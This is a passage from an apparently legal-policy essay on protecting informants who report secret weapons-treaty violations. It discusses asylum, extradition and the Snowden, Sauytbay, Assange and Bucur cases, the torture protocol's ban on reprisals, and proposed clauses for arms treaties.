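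Secrecy officials could then certify the record. If they rated it top secret, her sentence would start at ten years, and the court could consider the death penalty if it found the harm especially grave. No publicly known death sentence has gone to someone who reported a violation to an international body, so a long prison term seems more likely. Even if she described the violation without sending the record, prosecutors could charge her with supplying intelligence.

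Her government could lawfully give the inspectors the same record. The secrecy law lets agencies supply state secrets to foreign bodies after a review and a confidentiality agreement, and China would need this power to make the declarations a treaty required. Her lawyer could argue that information China had promised to declare was no longer secret from the inspectors. A prosecutor would answer that the law lets only agencies, not their employees, disclose it, and that declaring a fact confidentially to a treaty body does not make it public. As the law is now written, the prosecutor would be right, so China would have to change it before she could safely report the violation.

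## Edward Snowden, Sayragul Sauytbay and the limits of asylum

Chinese law gives an engineer no safe way to tell foreign inspectors about a treaty violation, so she would have to leave first and hope another country lets her stay. Edward Snowden and Sayragul Sauytbay both needed another country to take them in. Snowden, the American contractor who exposed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency, sought asylum from about twenty governments in 2013 and ended up in Russia. Sauytbay, a Chinese state employee who described the detention camps in Xinjiang, failed to get asylum in neighbouring Kazakhstan and then moved to Sweden.

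### Who counts as a refugee

Most countries base their asylum law on the 1951 Refugee Convention. *Convention and Protocol*, the edition of the treaty published by the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), explains that the convention brought earlier agreements together under a single definition. A refugee is a person outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution there because of their race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group or political opinion.

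Applicants for asylum must be outside their own country, without exception, and Norway gave this as its reason for rejecting Mordechai Vanunu. An engineer still working in her own country also has no claim, regardless of what she knows.

She must also fear persecution. States have never agreed on a definition, but a threat to someone's life or freedom for one of the listed reasons always counts. Prosecution and punishment for a crime normally do not, even if the person had political motives, as long as the sentence is in line with the country's general law. They can amount to persecution if the expected punishment is excessive or arbitrary, if the charge is a pretext for punishing someone's opinions, or if the law itself violates human rights. Asylum officials therefore have to judge another country's laws and courts, and they often do so by comparison with their own country's law.

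Finally, the informant has to show that the punishment is connected to her political opinion. Her opinion may be obvious from what she disclosed, but her government will reply that it would charge anyone who disclosed the same secret, whatever they believed.

Even someone who meets this test cannot be a refugee under the Convention if they have probably committed a serious non-political crime before arriving, or a war crime or crime against humanity. The exclusion for war crimes and crimes against humanity could affect informants in particular, because the people who know most about an illegal program have often helped to run it. A guard who reports killings in a camp may have to show that he took no part in them or acted under duress.

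American judges have considered whistleblowers mostly in corruption cases. In Grava v. INS (2000), quoted by the National Whistleblower Center, a federal appeals court held that complaining about one's supervisors is not always a political act, but that exposing corrupt government officials can be. Alicia Triche, an immigration lawyer writing in The Federal Lawyer (2013), cites two later rulings. In one, from 2011, the Board of Immigration Appeals, which hears asylum appeals, accepted that opposition to state corruption may be a political opinion. In the other, the court that decided Grava extended its reasoning to an applicant who feared a criminal protected by corrupt officials.

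These rulings would help an informant show that she had expressed a political opinion, since hiding a banned weapon is at least as political as taking bribes. They would help her much less in showing persecution, because corrupt officials usually retaliate with threats, violence or invented charges, whereas a government prosecutes a leak openly under its secrecy law, and the accused has usually broken it. Reported decisions that apply the refugee test to a genuine secrecy charge are hard to find, so an informant cannot predict the result with much confidence.

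### The ban on sending refugees back

Article 33 of the Convention forbids states from returning a refugee to a place where their life or freedom would be in danger for one of the listed reasons. UNHCR's *Guidance Note on Extradition and International Refugee Protection* (2008) explains that the ban applies to extradition as well as deportation. The ban also protects asylum seekers while they wait for a decision, and prevents a state from sending them to a third country that would send them on to such a place.

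A host country may return a refugee whom it has reasonable grounds to consider a danger to its security. The Federal Lawyer article suggests that Snowden's threat to American security could count against him under this rule, but the rule refers to the host country's security. Brazil could hardly have used it. Britain, which ran surveillance programs jointly with the NSA, could have argued more plausibly that Snowden had endangered its own security.

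Human rights treaties separately forbid states from sending anyone to a country where they would face a real risk of torture, and European states will not return people to face execution. These bans apply whatever the person has done. They could protect a Chinese weapons scientist whose past work excluded her from refugee status.

None of these rules obliges a state to give the person a permanent home. The refugee-law scholar Geoff Gilbert points out in *Why Edward Snowden Never Had a Right to Asylum* (2013) that international law provides at most a right to seek asylum, and that each state decides whether to grant it. Members of the European Union have agreed to treat one another as safe countries, so a German engineer normally could not get asylum in France.

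### Extradition and political offences

Extradition is the formal surrender of a person to another state for trial or punishment. Most extradition treaties require the conduct to be a serious crime in both countries. If a state asked Germany to extradite an informant for publishing evidence that her government had secretly breached an arms treaty, a German court applying this rule would have to consider that publishing such evidence is not an offence under Germany's own treason provisions.

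Most treaties also make an exception for political offences. Kapferer's 2003 paper for UNHCR, *The Interface between Extradition and Asylum*, traces the exception to nineteenth-century agreements, beginning with one between Belgium and France in 1834. Governments had some sympathy for people who fought tyranny, but they mainly wanted to protect their relations with one another. Once all states accepted the rule, any of them could refuse to hand over a rebel without insulting the government that wanted him.

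Treason and espionage generally count as political offences because they are directed only at the state. Yet Gilbert notes that courts have not always treated espionage as a political offence, and that some have considered whether the accused made money from it. A prosecutor can also add an ordinary charge, such as theft of government property. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Abridged Sketch of Extradition To and From the United States*, American courts generally require a fugitive to show that the crime was part of a violent disturbance such as a war or rebellion. They developed this test for killings and bombings, and do not apply it to pure political offences like treason. An informant who copied files in peacetime might therefore avoid extradition for espionage but not for theft.

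David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, benefited from the exception in November 1998. He had fled to Paris, and Britain wanted to try him under the Official Secrets Act. A French appeals court refused to extradite him because the charges were "political under French law", according to The Irish Times' *British bid to extradite former MI5 agent fails*. But The Independent reported that Britain was expected to restart extradition proceedings if he left France. He returned to Britain in 2000, and a court there later convicted him.

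Britain no longer has the exception. Its extradition treaty with the United States forbids surrender for political offences, but Parliament left this rule out of the Extradition Act 2003. The omission hurt Julian Assange, the Australian founder of WikiLeaks, when the United States sought to try him on 18 charges. According to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Assange Press Summary* (2024), the High Court held that the treaty gave him no rights he could enforce.

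The judges also rejected Assange's claim that the United States was pursuing him for his political opinions. The American prosecutor had sworn that the alleged crimes were the reason, and Assange did not accuse him of lying. This reasoning would defeat most informants' claims, because a prosecutor can usually say truthfully that he wants to try them for what they did. The court delayed the extradition until the United States gave assurances about the death penalty and about a foreigner's right to rely on the American guarantee of free speech. That June, Assange pleaded guilty to one charge under a plea agreement and went home to Australia.

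A government can also bypass extradition and bring a person back by force, as Israel did with Vanunu. Under American law, a court may still try a defendant brought back this way.

### Snowden at the airport

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Snowden had copied while working for an NSA contractor in Hawaii. The first showed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had not authorized this collection. Snowden had therefore exposed an illegal program, although he also took many files about foreign intelligence that revealed no breach of American law.

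Prosecutors charged Snowden with theft of government property and two offences under the Espionage Act, each carrying up to ten years in prison. He was then in Hong Kong, which has an extradition agreement with the United States. Hong Kong officials said the American request was incomplete and let him fly to Moscow on 23 June. He planned to continue from there to Latin America, but the State Department had cancelled his passport, and he spent almost six weeks in the airport's transit area.

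According to a commentary in HuffPost, the State Department may cancel the passport of anyone wanted on a felony warrant. Officials do not first have to decide whether a leak was justified, so the charge alone was enough to strand Snowden. Ecuador's consul in London had issued him a temporary travel document, but President Rafael Correa said the consul had no authority to do so.

Several European governments, including Austria, Norway and Spain, told Snowden that he had to apply from their territory. France and India turned him down. These answers say little about whether he was a refugee, because his requests may not have raised the question. His letter to Poland, which leaked to the press, did not mention the Refugee Convention, according to HuffPost's *Is Edward Snowden Protected By International Law?*

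Nicaragua, Venezuela and Bolivia offered Snowden asylum if he could get there. The journey would have been difficult even with valid papers. On 2 July several European countries refused to let the Bolivian president's plane cross their airspace on its way home from Moscow, apparently because they suspected that he was on board. The plane had to land in Vienna.

Russia has no extradition treaty with the United States, but President Vladimir Putin said Snowden could stay only if he stopped harming Russia's "American partners". Snowden withdrew his request, then applied again in mid-July. The American attorney general, Eric Holder, wrote to Moscow promising not to seek the death penalty and offering Snowden a passport that he could use only to return home. On 1 August Russia gave him temporary asylum for a year.

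### Was Snowden a refugee?

Human Rights Watch's *Countries Should Consider Snowden's Asylum Claim Fairly* (2013) argued that Snowden could claim asylum on the basis of his political opinion, since the Espionage Act offers no adequate defence to people who reveal matters of serious public importance. Gilbert disagreed because, in his view, the law under which Snowden feared prosecution was not persecutory, and the United States was not applying it merely because he opposed its surveillance.

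Most Western asylum officials would probably have sided with Gilbert, because they trust American courts. But he gives too little attention to whether the law is fair. Snowden faced up to 30 years in prison and could not have raised a public-interest defence. Chelsea Manning's 35-year sentence, imposed three weeks after Russia's decision, strengthened the argument that Snowden's punishment would be excessive. The much shorter sentences of Reality Winner and Daniel Hale later weakened it.

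The Federal Lawyer article interprets the Russian decision as a finding that the prosecution amounted to persecution. This probably overstates the decision's significance, since Russian law also allows temporary asylum on humanitarian grounds for people who do not meet the refugee definition. Russia also had an obvious interest in sheltering someone who had embarrassed the United States.

In October 2015 the European Parliament voted 285 to 281 to call on EU members to drop any charges against Snowden, protect him and prevent his extradition. The resolution was not binding, and no member state offered him asylum. The following year the Norwegian branch of the writers' group PEN awarded him a prize named after Carl von Ossietzky. Snowden asked Norway's courts to guarantee that the government would not extradite him if he came to collect the prize. The courts refused to rule before anyone had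 requested his extradition.

Snowden stayed in Russia, which gave him a three-year residence permit in 2014, permanent residence in 2020 and citizenship in September 2022. In 2020 he had said that he and his wife, who were expecting a son, wanted to avoid any risk of separation. Citizenship gave him a secure place to live but also subjected him to Russia's treason law, which is much harsher than the American law he had fled.

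### Sauytbay between China and Kazakhstan

Sayauytbay ran a kindergarten in Xinjiang and belonged to the Communist Party, which technically made her a state official, according to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Official's Testimony Sheds New Light On Chinese 'Reeducation Camps' For Muslims*. She said the authorities forced her to work in a camp from November 2017 to February 2018, and that she saw secret documents about the program there. openDemocracy's *Controversial trial in Kazakhstan sheds light on Chinese camps* reports that she told the court they also made her sign a pledge not to reveal state secrets abroad.

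Sauytbay's husband and two children were already in Kazakhstan. She had not seen them for two years because the Chinese authorities had taken her passport. Officials accused her of spying and demanded that she make her family return to China. On 5 April 2018 she crossed the border with forged papers.

Kazakhstan put Sauytbay on trial for entering illegally. She pleaded guilty and used the hearings to describe what she had seen. With Chinese diplomats in the courtroom, she said under oath that the camp where she worked held about 2,500 ethnic Kazakhs. Hong Kong Free Press (2018) reported that the diplomats would not answer journalists' questions. Her testimony strengthened her case against deportation, because she could now say that China might execute her for revealing a secret. An informant who speaks only after leaving her country can still qualify as a refugee, since the danger does not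 have to exist before she leaves.

Sauytbay had reason to make China sound dangerous, and the judge could not inspect the camp. But the China Cables, which journalists published the next year, supported her main claim.

On 1 August 2018 the court gave her a six-month suspended sentence and did not deport her. People in the courtroom cheered, according to South China Morning Post's *Cheers as Kazakh court thwarts deportation of Chinese woman*. But in October, Kazakh officials refused her asylum. AKIpress' *Kazakhstan denies asylum to ex-Chinese camp worker* (2018) reported that her lawyer blamed China's influence on the authorities. He had an interest in saying so, but Kazakhstan was an important partner in China's foreign investment program, and it also pressured other critics of the camps. The Diplomat (2019) describes how Kazakh authorities arrested Serikzhan Bilash, a naturalized Kazakh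 citizen whose group had recorded testimony from relatives of people who had disappeared in Xinjiang.

Officials twice extended Sauytbay's asylum-seeker papers while she appealed. Kazakhstan thus avoided handing her to China but never promised she could stay.

On 3 June 2019, Sauytbay flew to Sweden with her husband and children. According to The Local's *Chinese-Kazakh whistleblower seeks asylum in Sweden* (2019), Sweden had issued her an alien's passport for the journey, but her lawyer stressed that it had not yet granted her asylum. That autumn, press reports said that Sweden had granted her asylum.

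Sweden had turned Vanunu down because he applied from abroad, yet it gave Sauytbay papers while she was in Kazakhstan. A government that wants to admit an informant can therefore arrange the journey before the informant formally applies. Kazakhstan also let her leave, and may have been glad to see her go.

Sauytbay's asylum claim was easier to make than most informants' claims will be. China was detaining people of her ethnicity and religion, so she might have qualified as a refugee even if she had revealed nothing. A Han Chinese engineer who reported a secret weapon would have to rely on political opinion alone as the ground for asylum. China's closed trials and severe penalties would still make the engineer's case much stronger than Snowden's.

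### What a guarantee would need

Asylum officials normally decide a claim after an informant has spoken, fled and applied. By then she has taken most of the risk. To help her decide whether to speak, a state would have to promise in advance to admit her if she met published conditions.

The conditions would be hard to write. If the state promised to admit anyone who claimed to have evidence, people would invent evidence, and foreign intelligence services could use the promise to send in their own agents. If it promised to admit only those who turned out to be right, an honest employee who had misunderstood part of a program could be left without protection. A workable rule might require the employee to have specific evidence that she reasonably believed to be true. An independent body, rather than an intelligence service, could assess it confidentially before she left her country.

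She would also need travel papers that her own government could not cancel. The host would have to issue them before departure and check that airlines and transit countries would accept them. The papers would not help if she could not reach the airport. For many Chinese employees in secret posts, the only realistic chance to leave would be an approved conference or holiday abroad. An embassy can shelter someone who cannot leave the country, and some Latin American states accept asylum applications at their embassies, but the local government does not have to let the person travel to the border. Julian Assange, for example, spent almost seven years in Ecuador's embassy in London.

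Relatives need the same papers as the informant, at the same time. Sauytbay's husband and children were already Kazakh citizens living outside China, which removed her government's most obvious means of pressure. Most informants' families still live under the government being reported. The authorities may take a spouse's passport before the spouse applies to join the refugee, so a guarantee should cover the family before the report is made public. It should also cover parents and adult siblings if they are likely to face retaliation.

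The hardest part is finding a host willing to offend the other state. Norway's immigration officials were prepared to admit Vanunu until the government overruled them. To prevent this, the host's law would have to give the informant a right to enter and stay that she could enforce in court. It would also have to forbid her extradition for the disclosure, including on related charges such as theft. Assange's case shows why a treaty clause would not be enough in a country like Britain, where courts cannot apply it until Parliament has passed it into law.

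The promise also has to outlast the government that made it. Gilbert warned in 2013 that a later government in Latin America might not honour an offer to Snowden, and gave the example of Cesare Battisti, an Italian who fled to Brazil when France threatened to withdraw its protection. Ecuador gave Assange asylum in 2012, but a new president withdrew it in April 2019 and let British police into the embassy to arrest him. A right in domestic law would be harder to withdraw than a president's offer, and an offer from a second country would give the informant somewhere to go if the first withdrew its protection. Citizenship would protect her better still, because many countries do not extradite their own citizens.

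## Treaties that forbid punishing informants

Asylum helps only informants who can leave their country. A treaty can protect those who stay by forbidding their government to punish them. The European Convention on Human Rights protected a Romanian intelligence employee who made secret recordings public, although he waited more than 16 years for the ruling. A United Nations treaty against torture bans any sanction for talking to its inspectors. The main treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons contain no such ban, even though lawyers and scientists have proposed one since the 1950s.

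### Constantin Bucur's tapes

In 1996 Constantin Bucur monitored phone taps for the Romanian Intelligence Service, the SRI. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Bucur et Toma c. Roumanie* (2013), he noticed that his department kept its register in pencil and left out details such as the target's real name, the reason for the tap and the number of the prosecutor's authorization. Many of the targets were journalists, politicians and business people.

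Bucur told his colleagues and the head of his department, who reprimanded him and reminded him that he had children to raise. He then approached a member of the parliamentary committee that oversaw the SRI. The member told him that the committee would do nothing, because its chairman had ties to the SRI's director, and advised him to hold a press conference. Bucur held one on 13 May 1996 and made public 11 cassettes he had taken from work, including one of a phone call between a journalist's young daughter and her mother.

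Military prosecutors opened a case the next day. In October 1998 a military court gave Bucur a two-year suspended sentence for theft, for collecting and passing on secret information, and for disclosing details of people's private lives. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence in May 2002. Yet under Romanian law, officials faced up to five years in prison if they failed to tell the authorities about a crime connected with their work. To obey that law, Bucur would have had to go to the prosecution service, which was responsible for authorizing the taps.

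### The six factors

The Strasbourg judges applied a six-factor test from their 2008 ruling for Iacob Guja, a press officer in Moldova's prosecution service who had given a newspaper some letters showing political pressure on prosecutors. The judges weigh the factors together.

They first asked whether Bucur had another effective way to report. Romania had no procedure for SRI employees who discovered wrongdoing, and the superiors he could complain to were themselves responsible for the taps. The judges also criticized the member of parliament, holding that someone who sits on an oversight committee and hears of abuses should take up the matter himself and not leave it to a private individual. Going directly to the public could therefore be justified.

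The public interest in the information was easy to establish, because Romanians had lived under close secret police surveillance during communist rule. The Romanian courts had ignored this argument.

It was harder to decide whether the information was authentic. The government claimed that Bucur had misled the public, since prosecutors had authorized the taps. Bucur replied that they had done so afterwards, and that in any case the people on the tapes did not threaten national security. The military court had refused to examine the reasons for the taps. The government then refused to give the Strasbourg court the full file, saying it could not disclose top secret papers even to an international organization.

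The judges held that the government's refusal to give them the papers was a breach of the Convention. The government could have asked them to keep the papers confidential, or sent a summary, but did neither. The judges relied on copies that the journalist's lawyer had made by hand when she was briefly allowed to see the file. Neither the SRI's request to tap the journalist's phone nor the prosecutor's authorization gave any specific reason. Bucur did not have to prove that the taps were illegal, because he had reasonable grounds for believing they were.

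The fourth factor was harm, and the government did not claim that the disclosure had seriously damaged the SRI. The judges accepted that it might reduce public trust in the service, but thought the public's interest in learning about unlawful conduct was more important.

The judges also found that Bucur had acted in good faith, since he had gone to a member of parliament before the press and showed no sign of wanting money or revenge. They could have examined his motives more closely, because he had held the press conference in an election year alongside members of a political party and won a seat in parliament in 2000. But any political ambitions would not have made the recordings less genuine.

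Finally, the judges considered the severity of the punishment. Although Bucur did not go to prison, his conviction had damaged his career and could deter other employees from reporting abuses. The judges ruled unanimously that Romania had violated his freedom of expression and his right to a fair trial. He had asked for 500,000 euros for his distress and received 20,000. He got nothing for lost earnings because he had not documented them.

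### How a weapons engineer would fare

An engineer who reports a secret nerve agent plant would have at least as strong a claim to be serving the public interest. She would have more trouble on the question of harm, because her government could argue that she had exposed military technology. In Hadjianastassiou v. Greece (1992), which the judges in Bucur's case cited, the court accepted the conviction of an air force officer who had given a private company technical information about a missile. He had exposed no wrongdoing, so the case is a poor guide to hers, but it shows that she should reveal as little as possible about how the weapon works.

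In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights adjusted the test in ways that would mostly help her. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC and gave a journalist 16 documents about the tax affairs of multinational companies. A Luxembourg court fined him 1,000 euros. The European Court ruled in his favour by 12 votes to 5.

The judges confirmed that an employee who carefully checks her information does not lose protection if it later proves wrong, which matters to someone who sees only one part of a program. They also gave more weight to reports of unlawful conduct than to reports of conduct that is only objectionable or controversial, so a clear treaty breach would count for more than a disputed policy. They held that information can serve the public interest of other countries and their citizens, and the other members of an arms treaty have an interest in knowing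 that one of them is cheating.

Two other changes could count against her, and an accused government would cite both. The judges now consider all the harm a disclosure causes, not only the harm to the employer. They also said that courts must take into account what a secrecy duty is meant to protect, and that a disclosure may legitimately be a crime.

The Convention protects the right to pass on information "regardless of frontiers", so the engineer could argue that it covers a report to foreign inspectors. A confidential report would also do less harm than a press conference. But the cases described here concerned disclosures to the public or the press, so nobody can be sure how the judges would treat a private report to a treaty body.

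Verfassungsblog's *New Wine in Old Bottles* (2023) argued that the 2008 test did not suit whistleblowers' needs and that the new judgment still fell short. The judges refused to define a whistleblower and said that protection depends on the circumstances of each case. This flexibility helped Halet in court, but it makes it hard for an informant who is still deciding whether to speak to know if she would be protected.

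### What Romania did afterwards

The court can find a violation and award money, but it cannot overturn a conviction. Romanian law lets a defendant ask to have his case reopened after such a ruling. By the time of the judgment, Bucur had lost his post and lived with the conviction for more than ten years.

The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, checks whether states carry out the court's rulings. In 2016 it said that Romania still had more to do, according to the European Implementation Network's *Government surveillance in Romania*. More than eight years after the judgment, the Romanian government's *Information Note on the question of general measures* (2021) was still addressing questions about the country's surveillance law, the subject of Bucur's press conference. The note also confirmed that all internal SRI documents are state secrets and can become public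 only 40 years after they enter the archive, so a file archived in 1996 would stay closed until at least 2036.

Romania improved its laws on paper. A 2002 law forbids officials to classify information in order to hide violations of the law. Bucur pointed out that this law was already in force when the Supreme Court rejected his final appeal, and that the judges had not taken it into account. A 2004 law protects public employees who report wrongdoing, including to the press. In December 2022 Romania passed another law to carry out a European Union directive on whistleblowers, but the directive leaves the protection of classified information to each member state.

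The Convention also binds only the 46 members of the Council of Europe, which no longer include Russia. The United States, China and Israel have never been parties to it, so Edward Snowden, Gao Yu and Mordechai Vanunu could not have brought cases against their governments at the European Court of Human Rights.

### What the Tshwane Principles add

The Tshwane Principles, which are not binding, first limit what governments may keep secret. According to the summary in the Open Society Justice Initiative's *New Principles Address the Balance between National Security and the Public’s Right*, officials may withhold information only if disclosure poses a "real and identifiable risk of significant harm" to a legitimate security interest. They may never withhold information about serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law, and no agency as a whole is exempt from these limits.

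Under the Principles, an employee who follows the rules for disclosing wrongdoing should be immune from prosecution. If she breaks those rules, for example by going to the press too early, she should still have a public-interest defence. For other leaks to the public, the Principles favour using only workplace penalties, such as dismissal or the loss of a security clearance. A state that insists on criminal penalties should apply them only to narrow categories of information defined in a published law.

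The Tshwane Principles could still influence judges, as an earlier non-binding text did. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe passed a resolution saying that a whistleblower acts in good faith if she has reasonable grounds to believe her information and no unlawful or unethical aims. The Strasbourg judges relied on that definition in ruling for Bucur and repeated it in Halet's case, so it is now part of the case law that binds 46 countries. The Assembly endorsed the Principles in October 2013 and asked member states to take them into account. A lawyer defending the nerve agent engineer in Europe could therefore cite them with some hope of success, though they would be of little use in Beijing.

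### The clause in the torture treaty

Prisoners who complain to a visiting inspector risk punishment by the guards once the inspector leaves. The United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* (2002) created the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, 25 independent experts who can visit places of detention in member states and interview people in private. Article 15 forbids any authority or official to order, apply, permit or tolerate a sanction against anyone for giving the experts information, "whether true or false". Article 21 gives the same protection to people who talk to the national inspection bodies that members must set up.

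The clause applies to any person or organization, not only prisoners, and to any information. On its wording, it therefore protects a guard who reveals a cell whose existence his government has classified. It also forbids officials to tolerate reprisals, so a prison governor violates it if he lets other inmates beat a prisoner who informed.

Some treaty members have written the ban into their own law. New Zealand's *Crimes of Torture Amendment Act 2006* forbids punishing an informant through disciplinary proceedings, worse detention conditions or any other disadvantage, whether or not the information was true. A prisoner there can therefore rely on a statute, while someone in a country without such a law may have only their government's promise to other governments.

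Officials have punished informants despite these treaties. *Policy of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture on reprisals* (2016) sets out how this UN body responds to a problem with which it says it is "frequently confronted". The Subcommittee cannot fine a government or free a prisoner. It can protest in private, and if a state refuses to cooperate, it can ask the UN's Committee against Torture to say so publicly. In October 2017 it suspended a visit to Rwanda because officials had obstructed its work and it feared reprisals against people it had interviewed. It cancelled the rest of the visit the following year, which avoided endangering more prisoners but did not protect those it had already interviewed.

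The Aarhus Convention of 1998, an environmental treaty, has produced a tougher response. It gives the public rights to environmental information and forbids members to penalize or harass people for using them. Its compliance committee found that Belarus had persecuted opponents of a nuclear power plant. When Belarus then closed an environmental group that had complained, the other members voted in October 2021 to suspend its special rights under the treaty. Belarus withdrew from the convention a year later, and its activists lost the treaty's protection.

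### What the arms treaties leave out

All 11 articles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty concern the rights and duties of states. Members without nuclear weapons must sign safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The standard agreement requires the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets and gives its inspectors legal immunity, but it does not protect an employee who tells an inspector that managers have secretly removed uranium from their facility.

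The Chemical Weapons Convention also has no article that stops a government from imprisoning someone who reports a violation. It does require each member to make it a crime for people on its territory to do what the treaty forbids, so the manager of a nerve agent plant should in theory go to prison. Inspectors may interview a plant's staff, but representatives of the inspected state have a right to be in the room, so an employee who wanted to reveal a violation would have to do it in front of the officials most likely to punish her.

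In Resolution 1441 of November 2002, the UN Security Council gave arms inspectors in Iraq much stronger powers. They could interview Iraqis without government observers and take them and their families abroad to do so. The inspectors held some private interviews in Iraq but took nobody out of the country before the American-led invasion in March 2003. The Council could impose these terms, which few governments would accept voluntarily, because Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions.

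### Proposals to make reporting a duty

The American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed a much stronger United Nations in *World Peace Through World Law* (1958). Their plan required all countries to disarm completely under UN inspection. Anyone who knew of a violation would have to report it to the inspectors. No nation could penalize informants, and the General Assembly would make rules for rewarding them and giving them and their families asylum. The UN would also have its own courts and a standing force. The plan would have given informants a great deal of protection, but it required governments to give up most of their military power first.

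The physicist Joseph Rotblat made a more modest proposal in a 1993 essay on "societal verification". He had left the American atomic bomb project in 1944, when it became clear that Germany was not close to making a bomb, and he later campaigned for Vanunu's release. He argued that inspectors and satellites could never be certain of finding a small hidden stock of nuclear weapons, so a treaty banning them should also rely on ordinary citizens. Each member's own law would give citizens both the right and the duty to report suspected violations to an international authority. Rotblat expected scientists to be especially useful, since they would notice when colleagues stopped publishing or moved to unexplained jobs.

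A ban on punishing informants is appealing because a large secret program gives many people a chance to report it. Suppose 1,000 people know enough to expose a program, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so over its lifetime. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. If fear of prison cuts each person's chance to one in 10,000, the chance that anyone reports falls to about 10 percent. Legal protection could therefore make a large difference even if it persuaded very few people to report.

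However, people do not decide independently whether to inform. A government can choose loyal staff, divide the work so that few people understand it, and punish the first informant to deter others. The Soviet biological weapons program employed tens of thousands of people and ran for about 15 years under Biopreparat before Vladimir Pasechnik described it to the West. A program that needs only 50 trusted specialists would be even harder to expose this way.

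The most detailed clause is in the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, which lawyers, scientists and doctors from several disarmament groups drafted. Costa Rica circulated it at the United Nations in 1997, and a revised version followed in 2007. People would have to report violations to a new international agency or to their national authority, and this duty would override secrecy laws and employment contracts. The agency would keep reports confidential until somebody brought formal charges, except as needed for an investigation.

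In return, a state could not arrest, prosecute or try a person for giving information in good faith. Employers could not discriminate against her. If a national court or official ruled against her because of her report, she could appeal to the agency, whose decision would be final. Some draft AI treaties now include similar protections.

| Text | Protected recipient | Mistaken reports | Remedy for punishment |
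|---|---|---|---|
| European Convention, as applied to Bucur and Halet | The public, if other channels would not work or are unsuitable | Protected if the informant checked carefully | A ruling and compensation, years later |
| Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture | The Subcommittee and national inspection bodies | Protected, and so are false reports | Private protest or a public statement |
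| Non-Proliferation Treaty and Chemical Weapons Convention | None | Not protected | None |
| Model Nuclear Weapons Convention (never adopted) | The agency or a national authority | Protected if made in good faith | Appeal to the agency |

Under the Model Convention's duty to report, an engineer who stayed silent because she feared for her children would be breaking the law, and her government could use the offence against employees it wanted to get rid of. Romania imposed a duty of this kind when it convicted Bucur. A right to report would give informants the same protection without making it an offence to stay silent.

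Clark and Sohn's rewards are also risky. Money might persuade someone to give up a career and a home, but a large reward would tempt people to invent violations. It could also weaken the informant's case before the European Court of Human Rights, which gives less protection to people who disclose information for personal gain.

### Would states agree to it?

No state has accepted a clause like the Model Convention's. The 122 countries that voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017 had no nuclear weapons to hide, but they still left out any protection for informants. The torture protocol has more than 90 members, but only two of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, Britain and France, have joined.

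Governments have an understandable reason to refuse a clause that overrides all secrecy law. Someone reporting an illegal warhead could also reveal the lawful defences of the base where she saw it.

A narrower clause would avoid much of this risk. States that join an arms treaty usually agree to declare certain facts to its inspectors, such as a plant's location or the amount of material in it. The clause could protect an employee who privately gives the inspectors a fact her government was already obliged to declare. The government would lose no secret it had a right to keep from them. It could still punish her for publishing the fact, or for handing over designs the inspectors did not need. The German exception for illegal secrets does almost the reverse, because it protects publication and punishes a private report to a foreign power.

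A government that intended to keep the treaty might accept such a clause. One that planned to cheat would have strong reason to object, but its refusal would make the other members suspicious because the clause places so little burden on honest members.

### False reports

The torture protocol protects even false statements because otherwise the accused government could investigate itself, declare a prisoner's report false and punish the prisoner for it. Similarly, the nerve agent engineer's government could clean the plant before the inspectors arrived and then prosecute her for lying.

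A false report about weapons can do more damage than a false complaint about a prison. It can trigger an inspection of a lawful military site, which a rival state might want. It can also help start a war. An Iraqi engineer known as Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany, told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in trucks. US Secretary of State Colin Powell used the claim in a speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made it up.

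The Curveball case is a better argument for checking reports than for punishing informants. Within days of Powell's speech, UN inspectors visited the site Curveball had described and found a wall blocking the route the trucks supposedly took. The invasion went ahead anyway. A confidential report to inspectors who can visit the site is less dangerous than the same report to a government looking for a reason to fight.

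The torture protocol's complete immunity would still be too generous for an arms treaty. The standard in Halet's case fits better, because it protects an informant who turns out to be wrong as long as she took care to check. A treaty could allow states to punish deliberate fabrication, but the treaty body, rather than the accused government, should first have to find that the informant knew her report was false.

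### Who would notice the punishment?

A government can usually punish an informant under a pretext, such as by charging her with tax fraud, moving her to a remote post or refusing to renew her contract. Even when the real reason seems obvious, other countries may do very little. Chinese police detained the activist Cao Shunli in September 2013 as she was leaving Beijing for human rights training in Geneva. She had campaigned for citizens to have a say in China's reports to the UN Human Rights Council. While she was in detention, other countries elected China to the Council. She became gravely ill in custody and died in March 2014. UN experts protested, and the Chinese government denied mistreating her.

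An arms inspectorate would find such a clause harder to enforce because it protects an informant mainly by keeping her name secret. If it complains about her arrest, it tells the government that she was the source, but if it stays silent, nobody enforces the clause. She could reduce this problem by giving the inspectors written permission to name her if she is arrested. The inspectors could also interview many employees privately on every visit, as anti-torture experts do with prisoners, so that the government would find it harder to tell who had talked. States would first have to amend the Chemical Weapons Convention to keep the government's representatives out of these interviews.

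The treaty could also put the burden of proof on the government. If an employee reported a violation and then lost her job or her freedom, her government would have to convince the treaty body that the two were unrelated. If the government refused to cooperate, the treaty body could treat the refusal as a separate violation and decide the case on the evidence it had. The Strasbourg judges did this when Romania withheld the secret file on Bucur.

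If a government is found to have punished an informant, an immediate inspection of the place where she worked would be a more useful penalty than compensation or expulsion from the treaty. Punishing her would then lead to the inspection the government was trying to prevent. Compensation would mean little to a state hiding a weapons program, and expulsion could free it from inspection. The inspection would have to be automatic, because other states might never request it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been able to demand a short-notice inspection of any suspicious site since 1997, and none has ever done so.

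## Draft AI treaties that promise informants protection and asylum

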